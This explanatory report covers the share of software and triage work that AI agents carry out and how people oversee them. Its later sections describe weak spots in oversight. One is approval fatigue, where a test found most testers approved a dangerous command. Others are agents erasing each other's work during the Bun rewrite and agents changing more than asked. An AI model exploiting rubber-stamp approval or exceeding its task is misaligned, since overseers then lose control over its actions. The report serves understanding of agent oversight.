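# AI agents in software development and patient triage: how much of the work they carry out

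## What does it mean for an AI agent to carry out work?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or booking appointments. Most current agents run a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop with a set of tools. The model picks an action, a tool executes it, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Each action taken through a tool is called a tool call. Software developers use agents to write and submit changes to programs. In medicine, AI systems sort patients by urgency, book their appointments and, in a pilot in the US state of Utah, renew their prescriptions. How much of this work the systems carry out, rather than help a person do, depends partly on where a person checks it and partly on what one counts.

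### Agents, chatbots and fixed programs

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the definition above in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still define agents differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system works independently, while Anthropic, in another definition, emphasizes that the model directs its own steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and includes "little to no human oversight" in its glossary definition. This makes it harder to measure oversight of agents, because a coding agent would not count as one if a developer approved its every change. Ardic (2026), reviewing clinical agents, treats human oversight as a safeguard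 around the agent rather than one of its capabilities, so the amount of oversight can still be measured.

A chatbot with no tools to act with can tell a patient with a fever to see a doctor tomorrow, but the patient still has to ring the surgery. An agent with access to the surgery's calendar can book the appointment. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes the same distinction in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*: agents "take some action". His examples include preparing a summary for somebody to review, so even small tasks count, and a hospital learns little from the word "agent" about how much of its staff's work will be taken over.

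A fixed rule-based program can also book an appointment or block a payment, without using a language model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses its steps as it goes. A rule-based program always gives the same result for the same input, and when it goes wrong, somebody can usually find the faulty rule. An agent can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it can also make unexpected mistakes.

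Much automated triage is done by rule-based programs rather than agents. Symptom checkers have traditionally run on rules, as Patwardhan et al. note, and only the newer ones add AI components. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHS 111, England's national line for urgent health advice, works through fixed algorithms. Marketing can obscure this. The NHS Innovation Accelerator promotes Smart Triage, a British product for general practices, as the UK's "only fully autonomous AI-powered system", whereas the *Service Definition* (2026) from its maker, Rapid Health, lists "clinician-defined urgency rules" and pre-defined clinical logic with some "AI-enabled components". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a system that runs without staff is still closer to a rule-based program than to an agent if rules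 determine most of its steps.

### One coding task

Suppose users of a booking website report that its date form rejects 29 February. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, offers an agent that could take on the repair. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the agent works.

A developer writes an issue, a short description of the fault, and assigns it to the agent. This is the first point at which a person shapes the work, although a team can also set the agent to start automatically on a schedule or whenever somebody files an issue. The agent opens the repository, the store of the project's files, and looks for the code that checks dates. At this stage, the developer can ask for a plan and correct it before the agent changes any code.

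The agent then edits the files on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so its changes do not affect the version in use. In a temporary computing environment, it runs the project's automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. For example, a test might check that the form accepts 29 February 2028 and refuses 29 February 2027. If a test fails, the agent can use the error message to edit the code and run the test again. The developer can steer the agent during the session, which can last up to 59 minutes, but nobody has to approve individual edits. By default, GitHub also has the agent scan its code for security flaws and get a review from a separate AI before it finishes.

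The agent produces a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code, submitted for review. Most of the human checks happen at this stage. GitHub does not run the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, until a person clicks a button, though an administrator can remove this requirement. A reviewer reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. The agent cannot approve its own pull request or merge it (accept it into the program's code), and any approval must come from someone other than the developer who asked for the change.

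Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count its AI reviewer's approval toward the number of approvals a project requires for a code change (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and GitHub's guidance for its coding agent still requires a human to review and merge the agent's drafts. But a rule that every change needs an approval no longer guarantees, by itself, that a person has read the change.

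A merged change reaches users only at release, when a new version of the program goes into service. Some teams release automatically after every merge. Others collect a week's changes and test them together before release, which gives people one more chance to catch a fault. If a fault is found after release, teams usually undo the change, but some customers may already have encountered the fault.

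Anthropic says agents succeed at coding partly because they can use automated tests to correct their work, but that human review remains crucial for judging whether a solution suits the wider system. In the example, every test could pass while the same leap-year error remained in the part of the site that prints invoices.

### One request for care

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Unlike diagnosis, it doesn't require finding out what the patient has. Healthdirect, the Australian government's triage service, takes its online users through four steps. The first screens for emergencies and refers patients who report symptoms such as serious trouble breathing to the emergency number. The second collects symptoms, medical history and risk factors through follow-up questions. The third uses the answers to recommend care according to urgency,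 and the fourth finds a place that can provide it.

Some systems also book the appointment. Rapid Health's *Smart Triage* replaces free text with structured questions and sorts each request into one of four levels: same day, by the end of tomorrow, within five days, or routine. The practice chooses whether the system then guides the patient to a matching appointment or leaves the rated request for staff. An agent escalates a case when it hands the case to a person instead of deciding it.

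In triage, people can step in at different points than in software. Clinicians set the rules before any patient appears, and the practice decides which appointment slots the system may fill. Staff can check a rated request before the patient gets a booking, if the practice has set this up. After that, the next person who can notice a mistake is the clinician at the appointment, or the patient, who may get worse and ring again. Triage also has no equivalent of the automated tests an agent can run on the date form a hundred times before anyone relies on it, because nobody can try out an urgency rating on the patient beforehand.

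A triage rating can be wrong in two directions. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, such as giving a man with crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm an appointment within five days. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, such as referring a woman with an ordinary cold to the emergency department. Because under-triage can lead to a death, health services often accept over-triage on purpose, even though it means hours of waiting and takes up a place that someone else needed. Shaw and colleagues point out that NHS 111 may send patients to a higher level of care as a precaution when it has little information. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a system trades one error against the other, since a system could avoid under-triage altogether by sending everybody to hospital.

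The clinical evidence is much thinner than the evidence on code. Shaw and colleagues find little research on AI triage at a patient's first contact with the health service. They report that final decisions in the NHS remain subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not widespread. Ardic describes the research on clinical agents as mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with few studies that follow agents through routine practice.

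### Four levels of delegation

In both walkthroughs, people check some actions but not others. The checks can be grouped by when they happen. In prior review, a person checks each decision before it takes effect. In later review, a person checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they take effect.

| Level | In software | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes | The agent suggests a correction and a developer makes it | The system suggests an urgency level and a nurse decides |
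| The agent acts after prior review | The agent's change enters the program once a developer approves it | The system sends a prescription renewal once a physician approves it |
| The agent acts, with later review of every case | The agent merges its changes and a developer reads each one the next day | The system sends renewals and a physician reads each one afterwards |
| The agent acts, with later review of a sample | A developer reads one merged change in twenty | A physician reads one renewal in twenty |

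Utah's pilot of Doctronic, the AI system that renews prescriptions, is designed to move down this table. In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews the renewal soon after it has gone out. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the pilot was in its first phase in April 2026 and must show consistent safety there before the second can start.

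Researchers have ranked automation in similar ways for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, ranks agents by which of five roles the user has while the agent runs: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A physician who reads every renewal the next morning and one who reads a twentieth of them would both count as observers, though their patients have very different protection.

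If a system handles 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 afterward has a chance to catch every error, while one who reads a random 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Sampling can show over many months whether the error rate is rising, but it does little for the individual patient. Even a full review after the fact helps only if someone can still repair the damage, which is easier with a faulty line of code than with a missed heart attack.

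Prior review can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role. A developer who approves forty changes an hour is formally at the second level but in practice further down. The levels apply to individual actions rather than to agents, so one task can involve two levels. In the leap-year repair, the agent edits files and runs tests without approval, but a person must approve the merge.

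### What to count

The share of execution is the part of a defined body of work that an agent completes without a person doing or approving it. This share depends on how the body of work is defined. Suppose a team has ten tasks in a week. Its developers do two by hand and give eight to an agent, which opens eight pull requests. The developers merge five and reject three. One of the five is a mechanical change across hundreds of files, so the agent wrote 90% of the lines the team merged that week. A month later, one of the other four turns out not to have fixed the fault it was meant to fix.

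The agent did 90% of that week's work measured by lines of code, 80% by tasks attempted, 50% by tasks finished and accepted, and 40% by results that held up. Its share of execution is zero if the unit is the merged change, because a person approved every merge, but high if the unit is the single edit, because nobody approved the edits one by one. All of these figures are accurate, and a company can choose which one to publicize.

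Published figures use most of these units and some others. GitHub lets companies count the pull requests its agent has created and, separately, those that developers have merged, which distinguishes work attempted from work accepted. Anthropic counts projects, and reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This measure counts a project where an agent corrected a spelling mistake the same as one where it wrote the whole program. Counts of tool calls overrepresent software work, because a long coding job involves many small actions and a booking only a few. Anthropic warns of this in its own data, and adds that an agent that seems to work alone may have its work reviewed later by a person the company cannot see.

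In triage, an agent's work could be measured by requests handled, urgency ratings given, appointments booked, or patients who got the right care in time. The first three are easy to get from a computer system. The trade magazine Management in Practice reported an evaluation in which Smart Triage allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention. That figure counts bookings, whether or not they were appropriate, so it would include a patient with a heart attack who was given an appointment days later. To count the fourth, someone has to follow patients after the booking, find out how urgent each case was, and compare that with the rating.

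## How much software development do agents carry out?

Published estimates of AI's share of software work in 2026 range from 10% to about 30%, largely because each organization counts something different. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, searches public GitHub for agent-marked pull requests, which carry a public sign that an agent made the change, such as a bot account or a co-author line. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives their share in a small sample, and its *Languages* gives their share for a whole month. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical because so much other software depends on them.

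Two other measures come from inside companies. DX, which studies developer productivity, asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports their answers. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, counts pull requests that agents open with no human involvement.

| Source | What it counts | Where | When | Share |
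|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying, sample | Agent-marked pull requests | 1,805 recent pull requests on public GitHub | Up to October 31, 2026 | 21% |
| Amplifying, by language | Agent-marked pull requests | Public repositories in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | One million critical open-source repositories | October 2025 and May 2026 | 2%, then 10% |
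| Reock | Merged code that developers believe AI wrote | More than 500 organizations | First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% |
| Jellyfish | Pull requests opened with no human involvement | Companies at the 90th percentile | February 2026 | 14% |

The Jellyfish figure describes heavy users of agents, since the share was lower at about nine companies in ten.

### What a public mark shows

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* gives exact counts of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin, because these agents work through their own accounts or workflows. For Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agents of the code editor Cursor, it estimates the number from signs that the agents attach to their work. Most of the 30.1 percentage points in October come from these estimates. Claude Code alone accounts for 23.5 points, while the three agents with exact counts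 together account for less than one.

Amplifying calls its counts floors, meaning that the true numbers are higher. Codex leaves no mark when a developer runs it from the command line, and neither does Google's Gemini CLI. The number of signed commits (saved sets of changes) can also rise without any change in the work. Cursor signed almost none of its commits before February 2026 and about a million a month that spring, but much of that increase came from a change in labeling.

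But a mark can also exaggerate an agent's part. A developer who writes most of a change and asks Claude Code to tidy up the end may submit it with the same co-author line as a developer who had it write the whole change from a one-sentence prompt. The counts therefore give a minimum for the number of changes that agents contributed to, but the number that agents carried out could be lower.

Amplifying's two figures for October differ by nine points. The lower one comes from a sample of 1,805 pull requests. Amplifying counted about 9 million marked pull requests that month, which at 30.1% implies a total of roughly 30 million, or almost 700 a minute, so the sample covers less than three minutes of traffic. The result could easily depend on the hour, or on whether some project happened to be opening pull requests in bulk.

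Differences in detection probably contribute to the gap too. Agents other than Claude Code add less than two points in the sample but almost seven in the monthly count, mostly because of the estimate for Codex. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap and suggests that the two methods do not detect Codex equally well. The monthly figure is the better guide to October as a whole, although much of it is estimated.

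Another 8.4% of the pull requests in the sample came from dependency bots, fixed programs that propose updates to the outside code a project uses. Counting them would raise the figure for "automated" pull requests, but they don't necessarily use a language model.

The rate also varies widely by programming language. Agent marks appeared on 42.6% of pull requests in repositories written mainly in Swift, the language of most iPhone apps, but on only 16.8% in Java and 15.1% in Erlang. Of the agent work that Amplifying sampled and could classify by industry, 36% was in AI and machine-learning projects. Figures from public GitHub are a poor guide to how much agents contribute to the software that runs a bank or a hospital.

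AI World's 10% is lower partly because it is older. In Amplifying's data, pull requests marked as Claude Code's more than tripled between August and October 2026, so a figure from May is a poor guide to the autumn. AI World also covered a different mix of repositories, choosing projects that other software depends on, such as Node.js, and leaving out the many personal projects and experiments on GitHub. The projects it chose may adopt agents later, since a bad change could break thousands of other programs.

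The number of pull requests from people in these repositories also grew, from around 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then fell for two months in a row after March. AI World calculated that agents would overtake people there within a year if the trend held, but said this seemed unrealistic. It looks more plausible now that nearly a third of pull requests in Amplifying's wider count carry an agent's mark.

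### Code that the public cannot see

Most commercial software is in private repositories, which public counts don't include. GitHub's Copilot has 4.7 million paid users, but its agent opened only about 12,000 pull requests a week on public GitHub in late October. Many of those users may only accept suggestions as they type, but Amplifying also points out that GitHub sells Copilot largely to companies whose code is private.

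The DX survey does cover code written inside companies, but it relies on people's impressions. A developer who accepts a suggestion, renames two variables and rewrites a condition has to decide whether AI wrote the result, and colleagues may decide differently. The survey also counts all AI-written code, including code that a developer accepted line by line or copied from a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the code agents wrote. Because DX averages developers' percentages, someone who merges 100 lines a quarter appears to count as much as someone who merges 10,000.

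The average rose from 22% to 27.4% in one quarter. Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, had expected a larger increase after the much stronger models of late 2025, and suspects that most teams had not yet changed their habits to make use of them. Consistent with this, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8% among developers who used AI every day, and by less among occasional users. DX plans to compare these impressions with records from companies' code repositories.

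Jellyfish's count comes closest to measuring the share of the work that agents carry out, because it leaves out pull requests that a developer started or helped to write. But it covers only the opening of a pull request, which a person may then read, correct or reject.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a weaker condition than finishing the task alone. Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need for it, so a month-long project counts for more than a quick fix. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

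One could easily get a much higher number from OpenAI's figures. Its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI also reports. If the researcher also works eight hours, agents account for about 85% of all the hours. But this share counts a night spent on a failed approach the same as a night spent solving the problem.

### An invented example: 1,000 pull requests

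Suppose that developers and agents at one company open 1,000 pull requests in a month, all of the same length, and that the company merges every one.

| How the pull request came about | Number | Agent-marked | Part that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opened it after an automatic error report, with no person involved | 150 | Yes | All |
| A developer gave an agent the task, and the agent signed the result | 100 | Yes | All |
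| A developer gave an agent the task and submitted the result without a mark | 250 | No | All |
| A developer wrote it with the help of AI suggestions | 300 | No | One third |
| A developer wrote it by hand | 200 | No | None |

Counting pull requests opened with no human involvement, as Jellyfish does, would give 15%. Counting marks, as Amplifying does, would give 25%. Asking developers how much of the merged code AI wrote, as DX does, would give 60% if they remembered perfectly, because AI wrote all of 500 pull requests and a third of another 300.

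The figures also change for different reasons. If the company turned off its agents' signatures on the 100 requests in the second row, the count of marks would fall from 25% to 15%, although the agents did the same work. If developers overestimated the AI suggestions as half of the code rather than a third, the survey figure would be 65%. In a real company, pull requests also differ in length and reviewers reject some of them, which widens the gap between the figures.

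### How long a task can an agent finish?

Counting pull requests doesn't show how large each one is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the size of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR and elsewhere, introduced the time horizon.

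METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then has the agent try each task six times. Agents generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to predict the chance of success from a task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

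If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is one half, whatever *b* is.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

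The 27 hours measure a task's difficulty, not the time an agent spends on it, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 27-hour horizon is also unreliable on tasks of that length, because half of its attempts fail. How much shorter a task must be for dependable results depends on *b*. If *b* were 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, so a team that could tolerate only one failure in ten would delegate three-hour tasks.

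The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

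Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely, because a test needs enough tasks that are long enough for the best models to fail. The direction of the trend is therefore much clearer than any single model's position on it. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks. In April, Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

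The new tests also included work that a computer cannot mark automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

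METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion for success. The people whose work was timed for the human baseline were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who may need far longer than someone who already knows the code, so a task rated at 27 hours may take a company's own specialist much less time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of real tasks delegated by the company's researchers that agents completed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all the work at OpenAI. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks also changed over the period, so researchers may have become better at choosing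 what to delegate as the agents improved.

Agents' success rate varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length even if it fails at most tasks that would take an afternoon.

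The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart badly misleads people about software development by AI agents. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long.

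Part of this gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times. At a 50% success rate, that could explain nearly the whole gap, because OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. At an 80% success rate, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. Agents in real work seem to fail at many short tasks, perhaps because a vague request or a missing password can stop them on a ten-minute job as easily as on a ten-hour one. Naam's multiples rest on extrapolated horizons rather than direct tests, so their exact size is uncertain, but the 27-hour figure is probably too high to use for planning a week's work.

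### The Bun rewrite

Agents have finished jobs far longer than 27 hours with a person organizing the work. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

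Sumner made the main design decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the old program's structure. After about three hours of discussion, Claude wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read through the results. A trial on three of the 1,448 files came next.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some used commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands, then divided the work among four copies of the repository with 16 agents in each. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

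The agents took about two days to write the code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, but none of it ran yet. They then spent about 12 hours on some 1,600 errors from the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. After that, they worked through the failures in Bun's automated tests.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents' output. When a mistake recurred, Sumner had Claude change the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and tried out the program. One person could not have read the whole change in that time. It added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read at 500 lines an hour.

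The tests did much of the checking that a human reader would otherwise have done. Bun had more than 60,000 of them on Linux alone, and because they were written in TypeScript, they worked for both the Zig and Rust versions. The old program also showed how the new one should behave in almost every situation. Developers who build something new have neither advantage, so Bun's pace is a poor guide to how fast agents could write a program from scratch.

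Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it). The team has since fixed them all. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version it builds for users, so the public version failed even though the developers' own version worked. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

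The 11 days also end at the merge, before the new code reached users. Willison (2026) records that Claude Code began to run on the Rust version with a release on June 17, almost five weeks after the merge. Between the merge and that release, and afterwards, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and kept cleaning it up.

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent

GitHub took longer on a job of similar size. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

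The estimates of time saved at Bun and GitHub come from the engineers who led the rewrites, and no human team did the same job for comparison. Sumner says that without the agents, the Bun team would have kept the old program and gone on fixing its bugs one at a time, rather than have three engineers spend a year rewriting it.

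## How do developers supervise coding agents?

During the Bun rewrite, Sumner monitored the agents instead of approving their edits one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that ordinary Claude Code users move toward the same style as they gain experience. Anthropic considers this kind of monitoring effective oversight. Later evidence suggests that it works fairly well for keeping an agent on the user's intended task, but poorly for stopping the occasional dangerous command.

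### Anthropic's two sources of data

The study, from February 2026, uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked and who stopped it. The API covers thousands of customers and more kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next, so it analyzed 998,481 tool calls individually. It could see that an agent retrieved a patient's record, for example, but not whether the agent then answered the patient's question or sent the record to the wrong person.

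Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude estimate how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. When the researchers checked these ratings against data they could read, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The study's figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits, and they cover only Anthropic's models.

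Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on the API, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude had to judge whether each action was reversible from limited context, which may not show, for example, whether anyone kept a copy of an overwritten file.

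### How long agents work between instructions

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

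Turn length rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to the rise. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Within the company, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures support the conclusion better than turn length does, since a faster model can finish the same job in a shorter turn.

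Data from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The median Claude Code turn in that dataset lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses company records, puts the median at one minute, the shortest time its method can register, and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes.

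An agent may do little work during a long turn. In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to run a check that produced no output.

### From approving to interrupting

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked the user by default to approve each action, but users could turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

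Some of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to auto-approve alone, even if experienced users pay no more attention than beginners. Suppose an agent repairing the leap-year fault starts to edit the wrong file. A new user is asked to approve the edit and refuses, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user with auto-approve on sees the edit happen, stops the agent and tells it where the date checks are. Both users catch the mistake, but only the experienced user's response counts as an interruption. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

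On Anthropic's API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, but Anthropic could not measure users' experience there.

Anthropic argues from these results that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advises governments against requiring such approval, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument depends on users noticing when they should intervene.

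### What experienced users watch for

Interruption rates do not show whether people are watching. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In an uninterrupted turn, the user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching at all. The 9% interruption rate is also an average over experienced users' sessions, so many of the interruptions could come from sessions without auto-approve.

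Developers say they supervise coding agents to varying degrees. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions and oversight. About 69% of the 107 said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people probably do both, depending on the task.

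*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is less favorable to Anthropic's account. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Instead, the developers listed what the agent must not delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the job into small pieces before the run, then checked the result afterward. Small pieces finish quickly, which leaves little to watch. However, the interviews took place in mid-2025, and developers now delegate longer jobs.

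Developers don't seem to supervise agents more closely during long turns. In 83% of the longest turns in Jellyfish Research's data, the user was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. The data doesn't capture time spent reading output without typing, so it probably understates how much people watch.

When people step in, they are usually correcting the agent's direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) watch for agents that change the criteria for success partway through or build on their own earlier assumptions. One had set up monitors to catch agents that got stuck.

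Anthropic's own breakdown of 500,000 interruptions is similar. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone.

Users also correct agents after a turn ends. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. So most developers still check the agent's work, but they often do so after it has acted, which is too late if it has deleted the only copy of a database.

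### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests out of habit because there are so many. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the decision concerns what the agent should do.

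To find out whether people would notice a request they should refuse, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

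The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. People who reached their fiftieth request may also have been those who clicked fastest. But even if developers on real projects caught dangerous commands three times as often, most would still get through. The main weakness in Anthropic's February account of oversight is that people who miss a dangerous command when asked about it directly are unlikely to catch it in a stream of output before it takes effect.

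People's descriptions of their own habits only partly match the experiment's results. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others approved quickly because they had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow, since those approvals may reflect tiredness rather than preference.

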